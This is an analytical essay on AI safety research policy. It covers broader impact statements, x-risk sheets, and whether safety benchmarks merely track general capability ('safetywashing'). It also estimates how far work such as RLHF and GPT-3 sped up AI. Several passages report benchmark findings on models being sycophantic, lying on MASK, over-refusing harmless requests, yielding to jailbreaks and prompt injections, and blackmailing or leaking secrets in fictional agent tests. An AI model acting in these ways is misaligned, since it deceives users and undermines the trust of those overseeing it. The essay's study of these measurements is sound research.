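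Readers learn nothing about a particular paper from a caveat that applies to every paper in its field. This supports the critic's complaint about abstraction, although here authors used generalities to dismiss a risk rather than to claim they were reducing one. The x-risk sheet might do somewhat better because it has a separate item for red teaming, so a missing or generic answer is easy to spot. Authors can still choose a harmless objection and answer it themselves, as the completed sheets show.

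A general question about impact may also fail to flag capabilities externalities, because an author can honestly describe a large one as good news. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that 90 of the 300 broader impact statements discussed efficiency, often as a benefit that would save time, money or energy. Another 46 discussed how widely a method could apply, and 38 discussed accuracy, again mostly as advantages. Hendrycks and Mazeika would count many such gains as general capabilities, so an author reporting them on an x-risk sheet should tick the item for general goals.

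Long-term risks were equally hard to find. Only 31 of the 300 statements mentioned when consequences might occur, and most of those simply distinguished immediate effects from later ones. Privacy, fairness, robustness and safety were among the most common social concerns in the full set collected by Ashurst and colleagues. When asked an open question, authors seem to write about the harms their field already discusses. Funders who want to know about existential risk will probably have to ask about it explicitly, which favours using the sheet.

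Clear questions and examples also address a complaint researchers made in 2020. In the survey by Abuhamad and Rheault, 92 per cent said that examples would have helped them prepare their statements. Hendrycks and Mazeika supplied five and explained each item on the sheet. But Ashurst and colleagues attributed the problems with the statements to weak incentives as well as poor guidance, since authors had to submit a statement but did not have to meet any standard of quality. The sheet on its own also gives authors little incentive to answer well.

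The differences between subjects give some support to Woodside's restriction. Authors declined to write a statement for 25 per cent of papers on theory and 24 per cent of those on optimisation, but for only 2 per cent of papers on applications and 1 per cent of those on social aspects of machine learning. Statements on applications and social aspects were also much longer, averaging just over 200 words compared with fewer than 120. People apparently write more when the question is obviously connected to their work. However, length is a poor measure of honesty, and neither study tested whether the statements were true or whether they misled reviewers and funders. Claims that forms increase or reduce safetywashing are therefore still guesses.

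The requirement got researchers to discuss matters they would probably have left out. An earlier study of influential machine learning papers had found that their authors hardly ever discussed benefits or harms to society, but Nanayakkara and colleagues found a fairly wide range of social consequences across their sample. They also concluded that most authors had probably written their statements late in the research, partly because NeurIPS announced the requirement when many projects were well advanced. A statement written that late can inform readers but can hardly change the choice of project. The same would be true of an x-risk sheet that authors complete after the experiments. Funders could instead ask for one before they pay for the work.

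NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist in 2021, in which authors state whether they discussed possible negative effects on society. This discussion now counted towards the page limit, so it left less space for technical material.

The conference's 2020 ethics reviews had more definite consequences than most of the impact statements. Reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns, and if its technical reviews were strong, it went to a group of ethics advisers. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, report that 13 papers reached the advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their impact statement or removed problematic data. Researchers had submitted more than 9,000 papers, however, so the advisers saw very few of them. A funder would have fewer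 x-risk sheets to check. It could have someone outside the project read each one and ask about any empty boxes, and withhold money until the answers are satisfactory.

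## Whether measurement can separate safety from general capabilities

Authors who complete an x-risk sheet judge for themselves whether their work adds to general capabilities. Outsiders could check this with test scores, but only if a safety score reflects something besides general capability. When Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed the criterion, their data on this point was one plot of image classifiers. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., July 2024) made the same kind of comparison for dozens of language models and a wide range of safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring the answers. Hendrycks and Mazeika were among the coauthors, so this was not an independent test of their idea.

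### One capabilities score per model

Ren and colleagues used 27 base models, trained only to continue text, and 26 chat models, further trained to follow instructions. The chat models ranged from the very small Qwen-1.5 0.5B to Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B. All of them predate the reasoning models that companies began to release in late 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering.

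They collected each model's scores on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a passage). The scores went into a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out. Then they applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. If Bᵢⱼ is the rescaled score of model i on benchmark j, and wⱼ is the weight of that benchmark, then

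Capabilities score of model i = Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ wⱼ

An average model scores 0. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, Llama-2 7B scored −1.86 and the small Qwen model scored −7.56. The score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation among chat models and 78 per cent among base models. Models that do well on one of these tests therefore mostly do well on the others, but more than a quarter of the variation among chat models remains unexplained. A safety benchmark that depended on a skill the score doesn't capture could wrongly appear independent of capability.

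For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues arranged the scoring so that higher always meant safer, and computed the Spearman rank correlation between the safety scores and the capabilities scores. With n models and no ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of them differ by one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

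They also correlated each safety benchmark with the computation used in training, which they could estimate for 21 of the 26 chat models. Where a developer had not published a figure, they estimated it as 6 times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. This comparison answers the objection that the capabilities score merely reflects their choice of 12 benchmarks. In base models, the score and the computation had a rank correlation of 0.965, so a developer could raise its score almost automatically by spending more on training.

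### Which benchmarks track capability

Even tests that measure the same thing do not correlate perfectly. Ren and colleagues noted that the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82, and that their own capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. They treated correlations below 0.40 as low.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities score | Correlation with training computation |
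|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −0.31 | −0.15 |
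| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power seeking in text games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's opinion back | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. A company could train a larger model, report better results on TruthfulQA and MT-Bench, and call this safety progress, even though any larger model would probably have done as well. The MT-Bench result fits Hendrycks and Woodside's earlier view that training on people's preferences mostly makes models better at their tasks. The ETHICS result is more awkward for them, because Hendrycks had helped create the benchmark and both had recommended machine ethics as a field with few capabilities externalities. Ren and colleagues suggested that ETHICS tests a model's knowledge of what is right,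 whereas MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure its behavior. They warned against relying on this distinction without measurement.

The negative correlations mean different things. More capable chat models were more sycophantic, so developers could not expect scale to solve that problem, and there was good reason to count work on it as differential safety progress. For WMDP, the correlation is negative almost by definition, since the safety score rises when a model answers fewer questions correctly. A method could raise that score by making a model ignorant of biology in general, and only a separate biology test would reveal this.

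Small changes in a test could reverse its correlation with capability. BBQ, a test of social bias, has ambiguous questions, where the right answer is that nobody can tell, and others where the text gives the answer. Scores on the ambiguous questions had a correlation of −0.37 with capability, and scores on the others had a correlation of 0.77. Ren and colleagues criticized Google DeepMind for reporting scores on the second kind as a safety result, even though BBQ included those questions only for comparison.

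Ren and colleagues recommended that anyone who introduces a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability and try to design it so that the correlation is low. They also recommended that developers claim improved safety only for differential progress, and that researchers work on problems likely to persist or get worse with scale rather than those that scale will solve. They cautioned that a low correlation "does not necessarily speak to the quality of the benchmark". For example, a test that graded models by tossing a coin would have a correlation near zero.

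Chance also makes the low correlations hard to interpret. If the 26 chat models were a random sample, a benchmark unrelated to capability would still show a correlation of 0.39 or more, in either direction, about one time in twenty. Discrim-Eval's measured correlation of 0.33 is compatible with a true value anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.6. This is much less of a problem for the high correlations.

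Ren and colleagues also concluded that verbal arguments predict these correlations poorly and that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to machine learning research. Their evidence for this is weaker. They printed Hendrycks's arguments for and against each research area and then showed the measurements. Nobody had recorded predictions beforehand, so the paper doesn't establish how often informed people would have been wrong.

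### From a benchmark to a choice of research

The table helps predict which scores will rise anyway as models improve. But the criterion is about what a piece of research does to a model, and the table can't show the effect of a particular method because it compares models that differ in size, data, developer and training all at once. The table alone is therefore not a good reason for a funder to support work on sycophancy and drop work on truthfulness.

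The Brier score, which Woodside and Hendrycks had warned against because it also rewards accuracy, illustrates the gap well. Across chat models it had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy on MMLU, so it looks like a capability measure. Ren and colleagues split the score into two parts:

Brier score = squared calibration error + refinement term

For a model that always reports the same confidence c and is right a fraction a of the time, the first part is (c − a)² and the second is a(1 − a). Suppose a model is right 60 per cent of the time and always claims to be 90 per cent sure. Its Brier score is 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33. If a researcher gets it to report 60 per cent instead, its answers stay the same, but the score improves to 0.24 entirely because of better calibration. Ren and colleagues acknowledged that the Brier score may isolate calibration when people compare methods on one model.

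A low correlation can also hide the effect of a method. Root mean square calibration error, the square root of the first part, was 11.5 per cent higher on average in chat models than in base models, so the training that turns base models into chat models seems to have worsened calibration. But the error's correlation with accuracy was only 0.20 among chat models and 0.03 among base models, which could suggest that ordinary development doesn't affect calibration.

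Honesty research provides a more recent example. In the MASK tests described earlier, Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computation tended to be less honest. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes three ways to adjust the internal activity of a single model, Llama-3.3-70B, while it writes. These adjustments raised its MASK honesty score from 53.6 per cent to between 75.5 and 81.2 per cent. The correlation across models did not indicate that such a gain was possible, and it does not show how the adjustments affected the model's other abilities. Measuring that effect requires testing the same model's capabilities before and after the adjustment, as Hendrycks and Mazeika advised in 2022.

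Ren and colleagues knew of this option and doubted that it would last as a general practice. Researchers studying corrupted images had proposed metrics that controlled for capability, but later work returned to metrics that didn't. Ren and colleagues preferred to build the control into the benchmark. This is sensible for a public leaderboard, where every developer wants a higher score, but a funder with a few dozen grants can require the before-and-after tests. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) proposes using the same comparison to examine benchmarks: if a change to a model moves its safety score but not its MMLU score, the safety benchmark probably measures something beyond general competence.

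A problem can also be serious and still improve with scale. ImageNet-A consists of ordinary photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong, and scores on it had a correlation of 0.98 with normal ImageNet accuracy. A driverless car that misreads an unusual scene can kill someone, even if such errors become rarer with each new model. Rank correlations don't measure how fast errors decline or how rare they need to be. Suppose, hypothetically, that the rate of dangerous errors halves with each generation of models, from 8 per cent to 4, 2 and 1. Its rank correlation with capability would be perfect. But if an application required a rate of 0.01 per cent, developers would still need seven more generations, and they might deploy the system long before then.

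*The bitter lesson for AI safety research*, a forum post by members of the team, defends leaving such problems to capabilities researchers because the problems "will shrink in importance" as models improve. This argument works if models improve before the problems become dangerous. The post also concedes that a high correlation may mean that a benchmark fails to capture the property it was built to measure. A likely example is scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise a system that knows more than they do. Researchers have run oversight experiments with QuALITY and GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. A higher GPQA score shows that a model knows more science, but not whether a less knowledgeable supervisor could catch its false answers. The high correlation is therefore more a reason to want a better test than to abandon the problem.

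A reader of the post criticised the paper for using "slope" in a diagram without defining it in the methods section. A rank correlation ignores the size of differences, so a benchmark on which the best model beat the worst by half a point could still have a correlation of 1 with capabilities, even though no company could advertise so small a gain. The reader suggested reporting how much scores vary across models, or using the slope alone, because safetywashing requires a score that rises a lot with capability.

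Correlations also change as new models appear. ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, consists of examples chosen because they fooled the best language models of the time. Ren and colleagues thought it might once have measured something distinct from general capabilities, but by 2024 its correlation with capability was 0.82. According to the forum post, TruthfulQA had also been less correlated with scale in weaker models. The post predicted a similar change for sycophancy, with more capable models eventually becoming less sycophantic.

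The evidence on that prediction is mixed. Among small open models that interpret images, *SycoPhantasy* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.96 between size and the rate of sycophancy, the opposite of the 2024 pattern. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) finds only a small and statistically insignificant rise in sycophancy among models released since 2024. The task also matters. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), GPT-5.1 gave in to a wrong hint on 8 of 100 hard mathematics problems, while the much older GPT-3.5 gave in on none. On easier problems, GPT-3.5 gave in 24 to 32 per cent of the time. This may be because a model needs some skill to construct an argument that leads to the wrong number. A survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), concludes that the trend depends on the setting and that differences between model families, training data and test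 designs may partly explain it. The −0.67 correlation was therefore a reasonable basis for choosing to work on sycophancy in 2024, but it had become doubtful by 2026.

### Newer models and a wider set of tests

The largest later study is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026). It ran 53 models, including several reasoning models such as o1 and o3-mini, on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 benchmarks after removing those with unreliable rankings. It grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure and compared the average correlations within and between groups, instead of computing one capabilities score.

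Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with tests of other safety concepts. This agrees with the 2024 result, but the difference was small. It was 0.04 for all models and 0.06 for those released from October 2024 onwards, averaged over the four groups and ignoring signs. These tests therefore seem to resemble capability tests about as much as they resemble one another.

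Desai and colleagues also looked at individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they tested whether one hidden ability per model predicted the answers as well as two separate abilities, measuring prediction by the area under the curve, as in anomaly detection. Using two abilities improved it by 0.012 for pairs of an ethics test and a capability test, the same as for pairs of capability tests. The improvement was 0.062 for pairs of a test of refusing harmful requests and a test of not refusing harmless ones. Ethics tests were therefore about as hard to tell apart from capability tests as capability tests were from each other, which supports the earlier finding on ETHICS.

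Their results show two problems that the 2024 paper did not address. Safety tests with the same label often agreed poorly with each other, and models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones (an average correlation of −0.42). Hendrycks and Mazeika's chart of models A, B and C has a single safety axis. Researchers can plot a specific property on that axis, such as calibration or resistance to jailbreaks, but there seems to be no general safety score to plot.

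The other difficulty is the format of the tests. Desai and colleagues found that whether a language model graded the answers predicted how closely two benchmarks correlated. Once they accounted for this, benchmarks for the same concept no longer correlated more closely than benchmarks for different concepts. Most of the capability benchmarks in the 2024 study were multiple choice, while in the jailbreak tests another model judged free responses. The difference in grading may therefore explain some of the apparent independence of jailbreak resistance from capability. It can't explain all of it, because language models also grade MT-Bench, which had a correlation of 0.79 with capability.

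This study tested only single exchanges. The best evidence on agents, which take a series of actions using software tools, comes from *Safety, or Just Capability?* by Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), who are independent researchers. They ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models, once each, and describe their analysis as exploratory.

One of the benchmarks, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of an agent's actions and label them safe or unsafe. Its connection with capability depended on how one counts. Balanced accuracy, which averages performance on safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU. Specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly labels safe, had a correlation of only 0.16. The benchmark's main metric, F1, has a worse flaw. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time gets

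F1 = 2π ÷ (1 + π)

which is 0.69 for R-Judge, where 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe. This was higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with usable results, all of which did distinguish between records to some degree.

Wang and colleagues also showed that such correlations are unstable in small samples. The figure of 0.16 had been 0.85 for the first nine models. With seven models, specificity on R-Judge seemed to trade off against refusing or failing harmful tasks on another benchmark, AgentHarm (a correlation of −0.64), but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. In fictional scenarios where an agent could blackmail someone or leak secrets, models with more knowledge at first tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety. The correlation was −0.16 in a larger set of 40 models, but the uncertainty was too wide to tell whether it had really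 changed.

Two large public competitions to attack AI agents also point to a weak relationship between capability and robustness. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports little or no consistent connection. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), attacks succeeded slightly less often against more capable models, but the correlation of −0.31 was not statistically significant. These results roughly match the low correlations for jailbreaks in 2024. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) is somewhat more worrying. It reviews 40 agent benchmarks, several of which gave preliminary signs that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own.

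No one appears to have repeated the 2024 procedure on reasoning models alone. Desai and colleagues divided their models by release date, so the newer half includes both reasoning models and others. Narrower comparisons give mixed results. In one experiment in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ-32B's resistance to instructions hidden in its input rose from about 35 to 75 per cent when it could use 16,000 tokens to think instead of 100. Resistance to harmful requests stayed about the same across the models tested. *MME-Safety* (2026) finds that step-by-step reasoning made safety worse in a study of 17 models that handle both images and text. In a test of sycophancy in agents, *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the reasoning model o3 gave in to pressure more often than GPT-4.1 (18 against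 13 per cent), though GPT-4.1 already agreed so readily that it had little room to give way further. On MASK, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lied less often than DeepSeek-V3 (42.9 against 53.5 per cent), but o3-mini lied more often than GPT-4o (48.6 against 44.5 per cent).

Differences between developers may matter more for safety than reasoning or general capability. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar knowledge scores differed considerably in safety depending on which company made them. The MASK team likewise attributed higher honesty mainly to design decisions and later training. If that is right, developers can change how a model behaves without making it much more or less capable, as the criterion requires. But comparing whole companies doesn't identify which of a company's methods made the difference or how that method affected capabilities, and tests of knowledge may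 miss abilities that agents rely on.

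## How much safety research has sped up AI

Before-and-after tests can measure how a method changes a model's abilities, but not how much sooner very powerful AI will arrive because of it. The dispute between Hendrycks and Christiano over strictness depends largely on the size of that speedup. If all safety research together brings very powerful AI forward by a few days, a rule that makes researchers give up good projects probably does more harm than good. The rule looks much better if the speedup is several months.

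### Two rough estimates

In his exchange with Hendrycks, Christiano supposed that 10 per cent of AI researchers work on safety and that none of them worry about capabilities externalities. He expected them to speed up overall progress by less than 1 per cent. He guessed that 10 per cent more people working directly on capabilities would speed it up by about 3 per cent. The gain would be smaller than 10 per cent because many people already work on the same problems and because progress also depends on computing power. Safety researchers would add even less because they aren't trying to speed up progress.

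One per cent of ten years is about five weeks. Christiano called the argument rough and made in advance of the facts, and said people should look at the details of each case. It assumes that the average safety researcher contributes less than a third as much to capabilities as the average capabilities researcher. Another participant disputed this, arguing that some of the most valuable ideas come from people worried about AI safety, who are unusually good at picturing very powerful AI.

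A fuller estimate appeared in the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. The commenter was apparently Christiano himself, in which case the two estimates are not independent. It has three factors:

- A is the number of researchers working on existential safety as a share of all AI researchers, put at 1 or 10 per cent.
- B is how much those researchers advance capabilities if they ignore externalities, compared with what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly. The commenter guessed 10 per cent.
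- C is the harm of accelerating capabilities by a month divided by the benefit of accelerating safety research by a month, which corresponds to X in Christiano's formula for net benefit. The commenter guessed 10.

Harm from acceleration ÷ benefit from safety research = A × B × C

If A is 10 per cent, a year of safety research brings capabilities forward by 1 per cent of a year (10 per cent of 10 per cent), or nearly four days. Since C is 10, this does as much harm as losing about 37 days of safety research, so the harm is 10 per cent of the benefit from the year's research. If A is 1 per cent, the harm is 1 per cent of the benefit.

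The commenter thought even these figures were too high. Better chips, experience with products and a growing supply of skilled people also bring powerful AI closer, so capabilities research may account for less than 30 per cent of the total effect. Multiplying by 0.3 gives a range of 0.3 to 3 per cent, and the commenter's estimate was about 1 per cent. Avoiding 30 per cent of safety topics would do at least two to four times as much damage as cutting all safety output by 30 per cent, because researchers would crowd into the remaining topics. This multiplier must be rough, since four times 30 per cent is more than the whole output.

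The most important factor is the one people are least sure of, because doubling any factor doubles the result. The commenter thought this was B. Many people in the safety community seemed to put B near 100 per cent, and some put it at ten times the effect of ordinary capabilities work for the kinds of alignment research they considered good.

| B, with C at 10 | Harm as a share of benefit if A is 1% | Harm as a share of benefit if A is 10% |
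|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 100% | 10% | 100% |
| 1,000% | 100% | 1,000% |

C is nearly as uncertain, and the commenter expected it to rise as the wider world responded to AI. If C were 100, safety research would break even if A and B were both 10 per cent.

The average value of B is also a poor guide to any particular project. Suppose that one safety project in a hundred advances capabilities ten times as much as ordinary capabilities work, and the other 99 don't advance them at all. The average is still 10 per cent, but one project causes all the harm. So although a low average is a good argument against restricting all safety researchers, it is a weak defence of a project that somebody has singled out.

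### Whether small steps compound

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that a small advance can have large effects later because progress often looks exponential for a time. One commenter replied that exponential growth does not work this way. If capability grows at a constant rate k, a project that multiplies present capability by (1 + g) brings every later milestone forward by

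ln(1 + g) ÷ k

One measure of how much a project sped up AI is the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same gain. If capability doubled every year and a project added 2 per cent to it, every later milestone would arrive about ten days earlier, however distant it was.

Another commenter suggested that the argument might work for hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with capability. In the simplest version, where the growth rate is proportional to capability, a 2 per cent gain in capability ten years before the end point brings it forward by about ten weeks, while the same gain one year before brings it forward by about one week. Early externalities would then deserve more weight than they get in Christiano's percentages. Such growth is more plausible if AI systems do much of the research that improves their successors.

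### RLHF and ChatGPT

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train one model to predict which outputs people prefer, then train another to produce outputs that the first scores highly.

An alignment team at OpenAI used RLHF to make InstructGPT, a language model that follows instructions. Hendrycks argued that this work made ChatGPT arrive far earlier, which made Google more competitive in AI and drew many billions of dollars into the field. Christiano blamed the RLHF work less than the release of ChatGPT, which OpenAI let anybody use at the company's expense. Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant much earlier and used it for research with almost no publicity, although it believed that demonstrations would help it raise money. Christiano thought people should object to laboratories generating hype for their own benefit, rather than to safety research making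 products more viable. He added that it wasn't obvious OpenAI had sought the hype.

Anthropic's restraint shows that a company could have the method without starting a race. But once several companies can build a good assistant, any one of them can start the race by releasing its own.

Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, posted on 25 January 2023. He argued that researchers can hardly study the harder problems of alignment until someone has implemented the basic solution. He also thought that RLHF mattered little to companies' revenue at the time, since imitation learning, in which a model copies good examples, worked nearly as well. His wild guess was that he ranked among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. He thought his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to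 2020 had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days (0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days).

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic estimated that ChatGPT had led to $10 billion of extra investment in AI. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so the extra money would be 2 to 5 per cent of the total. Christiano could accept that percentage, and guessed that such an increase would bring very powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought it forward by one to four weeks overall.

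The critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks. The critic thought much of the new money would go directly towards very powerful AI, making each dollar perhaps three to five times as harmful as an average dollar of AI investment. The critic also thought ChatGPT might have changed the race between Google and Microsoft. A third person thought the investment totals were inflated and suggested about $50 billion for the major companies combined.

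The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which implies that RLHF accelerated AI by at least four to eight weeks. If C is 10, RLHF would need to have advanced safety research by 40 to 80 weeks to offset this. Christiano estimated an acceleration of only a few days, which a month or two of safety progress would offset. He also thought C had been much lower than 10 in earlier years, when few people were doing anything useful to prepare for AI.

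Most of the remaining disagreement concerns what would have happened without RLHF. Two of OpenAI's earlier models provide a partial test. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate outputs that human reviewers had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning against a model of human preferences. Christiano thought the difference between them was modest. One commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* had tried to hold conversations with text-davinci-002 and found ChatGPT much better, while another attributed ChatGPT's popularity to its free and convenient chat interface. Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 can't settle the matter, because OpenAI may have trained them on different data. Both also relied on human ratings, so the comparison is better evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning than about the effect of human feedback.

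The critic drew a stronger conclusion from Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot. An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained it on example conversations without RLHF, and the critic called the result "economically unviable". Another commenter added that average scores on ordinary tests may be a poor measure of how a chatbot responds to people trying to make it misbehave, which is what a large company fears. If the guess is right, imitation was a poorer substitute for RLHF than Christiano believed, though Microsoft also released Sydney in a hurry.

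Christiano and the critic also disagreed about how soon somebody else would have developed RLHF. According to the critic, no capabilities-focused lab had set up its own RLHF system before ChatGPT except Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI staff. Christiano replied that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Schulman is a weak example, because he had safety motives of his own and coauthored *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* with Hendrycks.

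Christiano's work on RLHF did less harm and less good if others were about to develop it anyway. One commenter concluded that the work was either neutral or harmful. Christiano answered that doing things sooner is the main effect anybody has in science and engineering, and that the harms and benefits still have to be compared. He is right, but this means that when he discounts the acceleration because others would soon have developed RLHF, he has to discount the safety benefit just as heavily.

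Christiano also conceded, in Hendrycks's favour, that most of the safety research meant to build on RLHF worked poorly with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models. Some of this research needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected. Safety researchers could have waited for other people to develop RLHF and spent those years on approaches that suited smaller models.

### GPT-3

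Christiano thought the better argument that safety-minded people had done harm was about their role in training large language models. In his view, AI researchers consistently overvalued clever ideas and undervalued spending money on bigger models. If people worried about safety had sped up AI, it was almost entirely by correcting this mistake sooner, especially through GPT-3. OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type.

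Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI and co-invented RLHF. In *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, a Future of Life Institute interview about the company's founding, the speakers list GPT-3 and safety research among the same group's earlier work. Christiano's estimate of less than 1 per cent excludes GPT-3. He did not regard it as a side effect of safety work, because the people involved had deliberately pursued what they expected to be a big advance in capabilities.

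RLHF research is harder to separate from GPT-3 than that suggests. Amodei later said the whole reason for scaling up the models was that the existing ones weren't smart enough for RLHF, and a colleague said the work belonged to OpenAI's safety team. If RLHF research was part of the reason for building GPT-3, some of GPT-3's effect should be attributed to that research, and the estimate of a few days is probably much too low.

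OpenAI's rivals were slow to follow. According to the journalist Karen Hao, Google's leaders did not adopt a proposal to pool computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them, and Meta's leaders showed little interest in large language models before then. Some critics have guessed that a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later without OpenAI. However, ordinary language researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind GPT-3. Alec Radford developed the GPT approach at OpenAI independently of alignment work, and other leaders there also wanted larger models.

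Delaying the product by years would have delayed very powerful AI by less. Chips would have kept improving, and Christiano expected companies that started later to scale up faster. Even so, GPT-3 probably sped up AI more than any of the disputed side effects did, and Hendrycks and Christiano disagree less about it than about RLHF. Hendrycks's rule would exclude a project like GPT-3, and Christiano was also wary of building larger models early.

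### Interpretability and the H3 architecture

Hendrycks defended his favourable view of interpretability, the study of how models work internally, by saying that he could not name a state-of-the-art model whose accuracy it had improved. Another participant in the discussion expected interpretability to inspire better architectures, and cited *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) as an example.

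Transformers use attention, which compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. State space models instead keep a running summary of the text, which takes less computation for long texts, but in 2022 they were worse than transformers at language. To find out why, Fu and colleagues used two small tasks. In the induction head task, a special marker appears twice, and the second time the model has to produce the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model is given several pairs of keys and values and has to produce the right value when one of the keys returns.

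Fu and colleagues took part of this approach from interpretability research by Olsson and colleagues, who had argued that the ability to do such tasks explains most of transformers' in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the text they are given. Older state space models did badly on these tasks, so Fu and colleagues designed a layer, H3, to add the missing abilities. One part of H3 keeps the most recent tokens, another stores information for the rest of the text, and multiplying their outputs with the input lets the layer compare tokens.

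They also trained larger models on web text and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better.

| Design | Induction head score | Associative recall score | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces (older) | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
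| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 | – |

On its own, H3 closed most of the gap with the transformer. The version that beat the transformer also had two attention layers, and in that version the new design made little difference. Gated State Spaces, an older design that fails the induction head task almost completely, was only 0.2 points behind H3 when it also had two attention layers. The older design could therefore have provided 0.8 of the 1.0 points by which the H3 hybrid beat the transformer. Interpretability was also only one of several influences on H3. Fu and colleagues drew on linear attention, a form of attention that needs less compute, and associative recall was an existing test.

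H3 did have successors, and *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) describes H3's code for running efficiently on graphics chips as a direct ancestor of later methods. Mamba, a later state space model, learned as much as transformers from the same amount of computation and can generate text with less. One LessWrong writer called this line of work the strongest argument that interpretability has concrete capabilities externalities, but doubted that interpretability deserved much of the credit. A comment on *Interpretability externalities case study* advises against drawing strong conclusions from H3 either way, since few changes to neural network structure last. The discussion there names attention, skip connections and layer normalisation among the exceptions.

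This example doesn't contradict Hendrycks's statement, because Fu and colleagues scaled their hybrid only to 2.7 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3 has. But his statement was about accuracy, and his own list of general capabilities includes efficiency. The H3 hybrid generated text 2.4 times faster than a transformer, so it has a capabilities externality by his definition, regardless of how much interpretability research contributed to the speedup. Christopher Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, described a policy that fits this evidence better than exempting the whole field. The policy is to assume no research area is automatically safe to publish and to weigh the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of accelerating AI.

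### Evidence that would narrow the estimates

A company could test how much RLHF matters by training copies of one base model with RLHF and with the best alternatives, then offering them to the public through the same interface. The trial would have to include people who try to make the models misbehave, since Sydney's troubles suggest that the methods differ most with such users. It would measure how much RLHF adds to a product, but not how soon someone else would have invented it. Historians would need dated records from laboratories without safety teams, and the investment plans Google and Microsoft had made before ChatGPT, to estimate that.

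To estimate A × B directly for the field as a whole, researchers could take a random sample of the techniques in today's leading models, trace where each came from, and measure how much worse the models perform without it. The estimate would be the share of the improvement that came from safety research. Researchers would first have to decide whether to count GPT-3 as safety research, and that decision could change the result more than any of the measurements.

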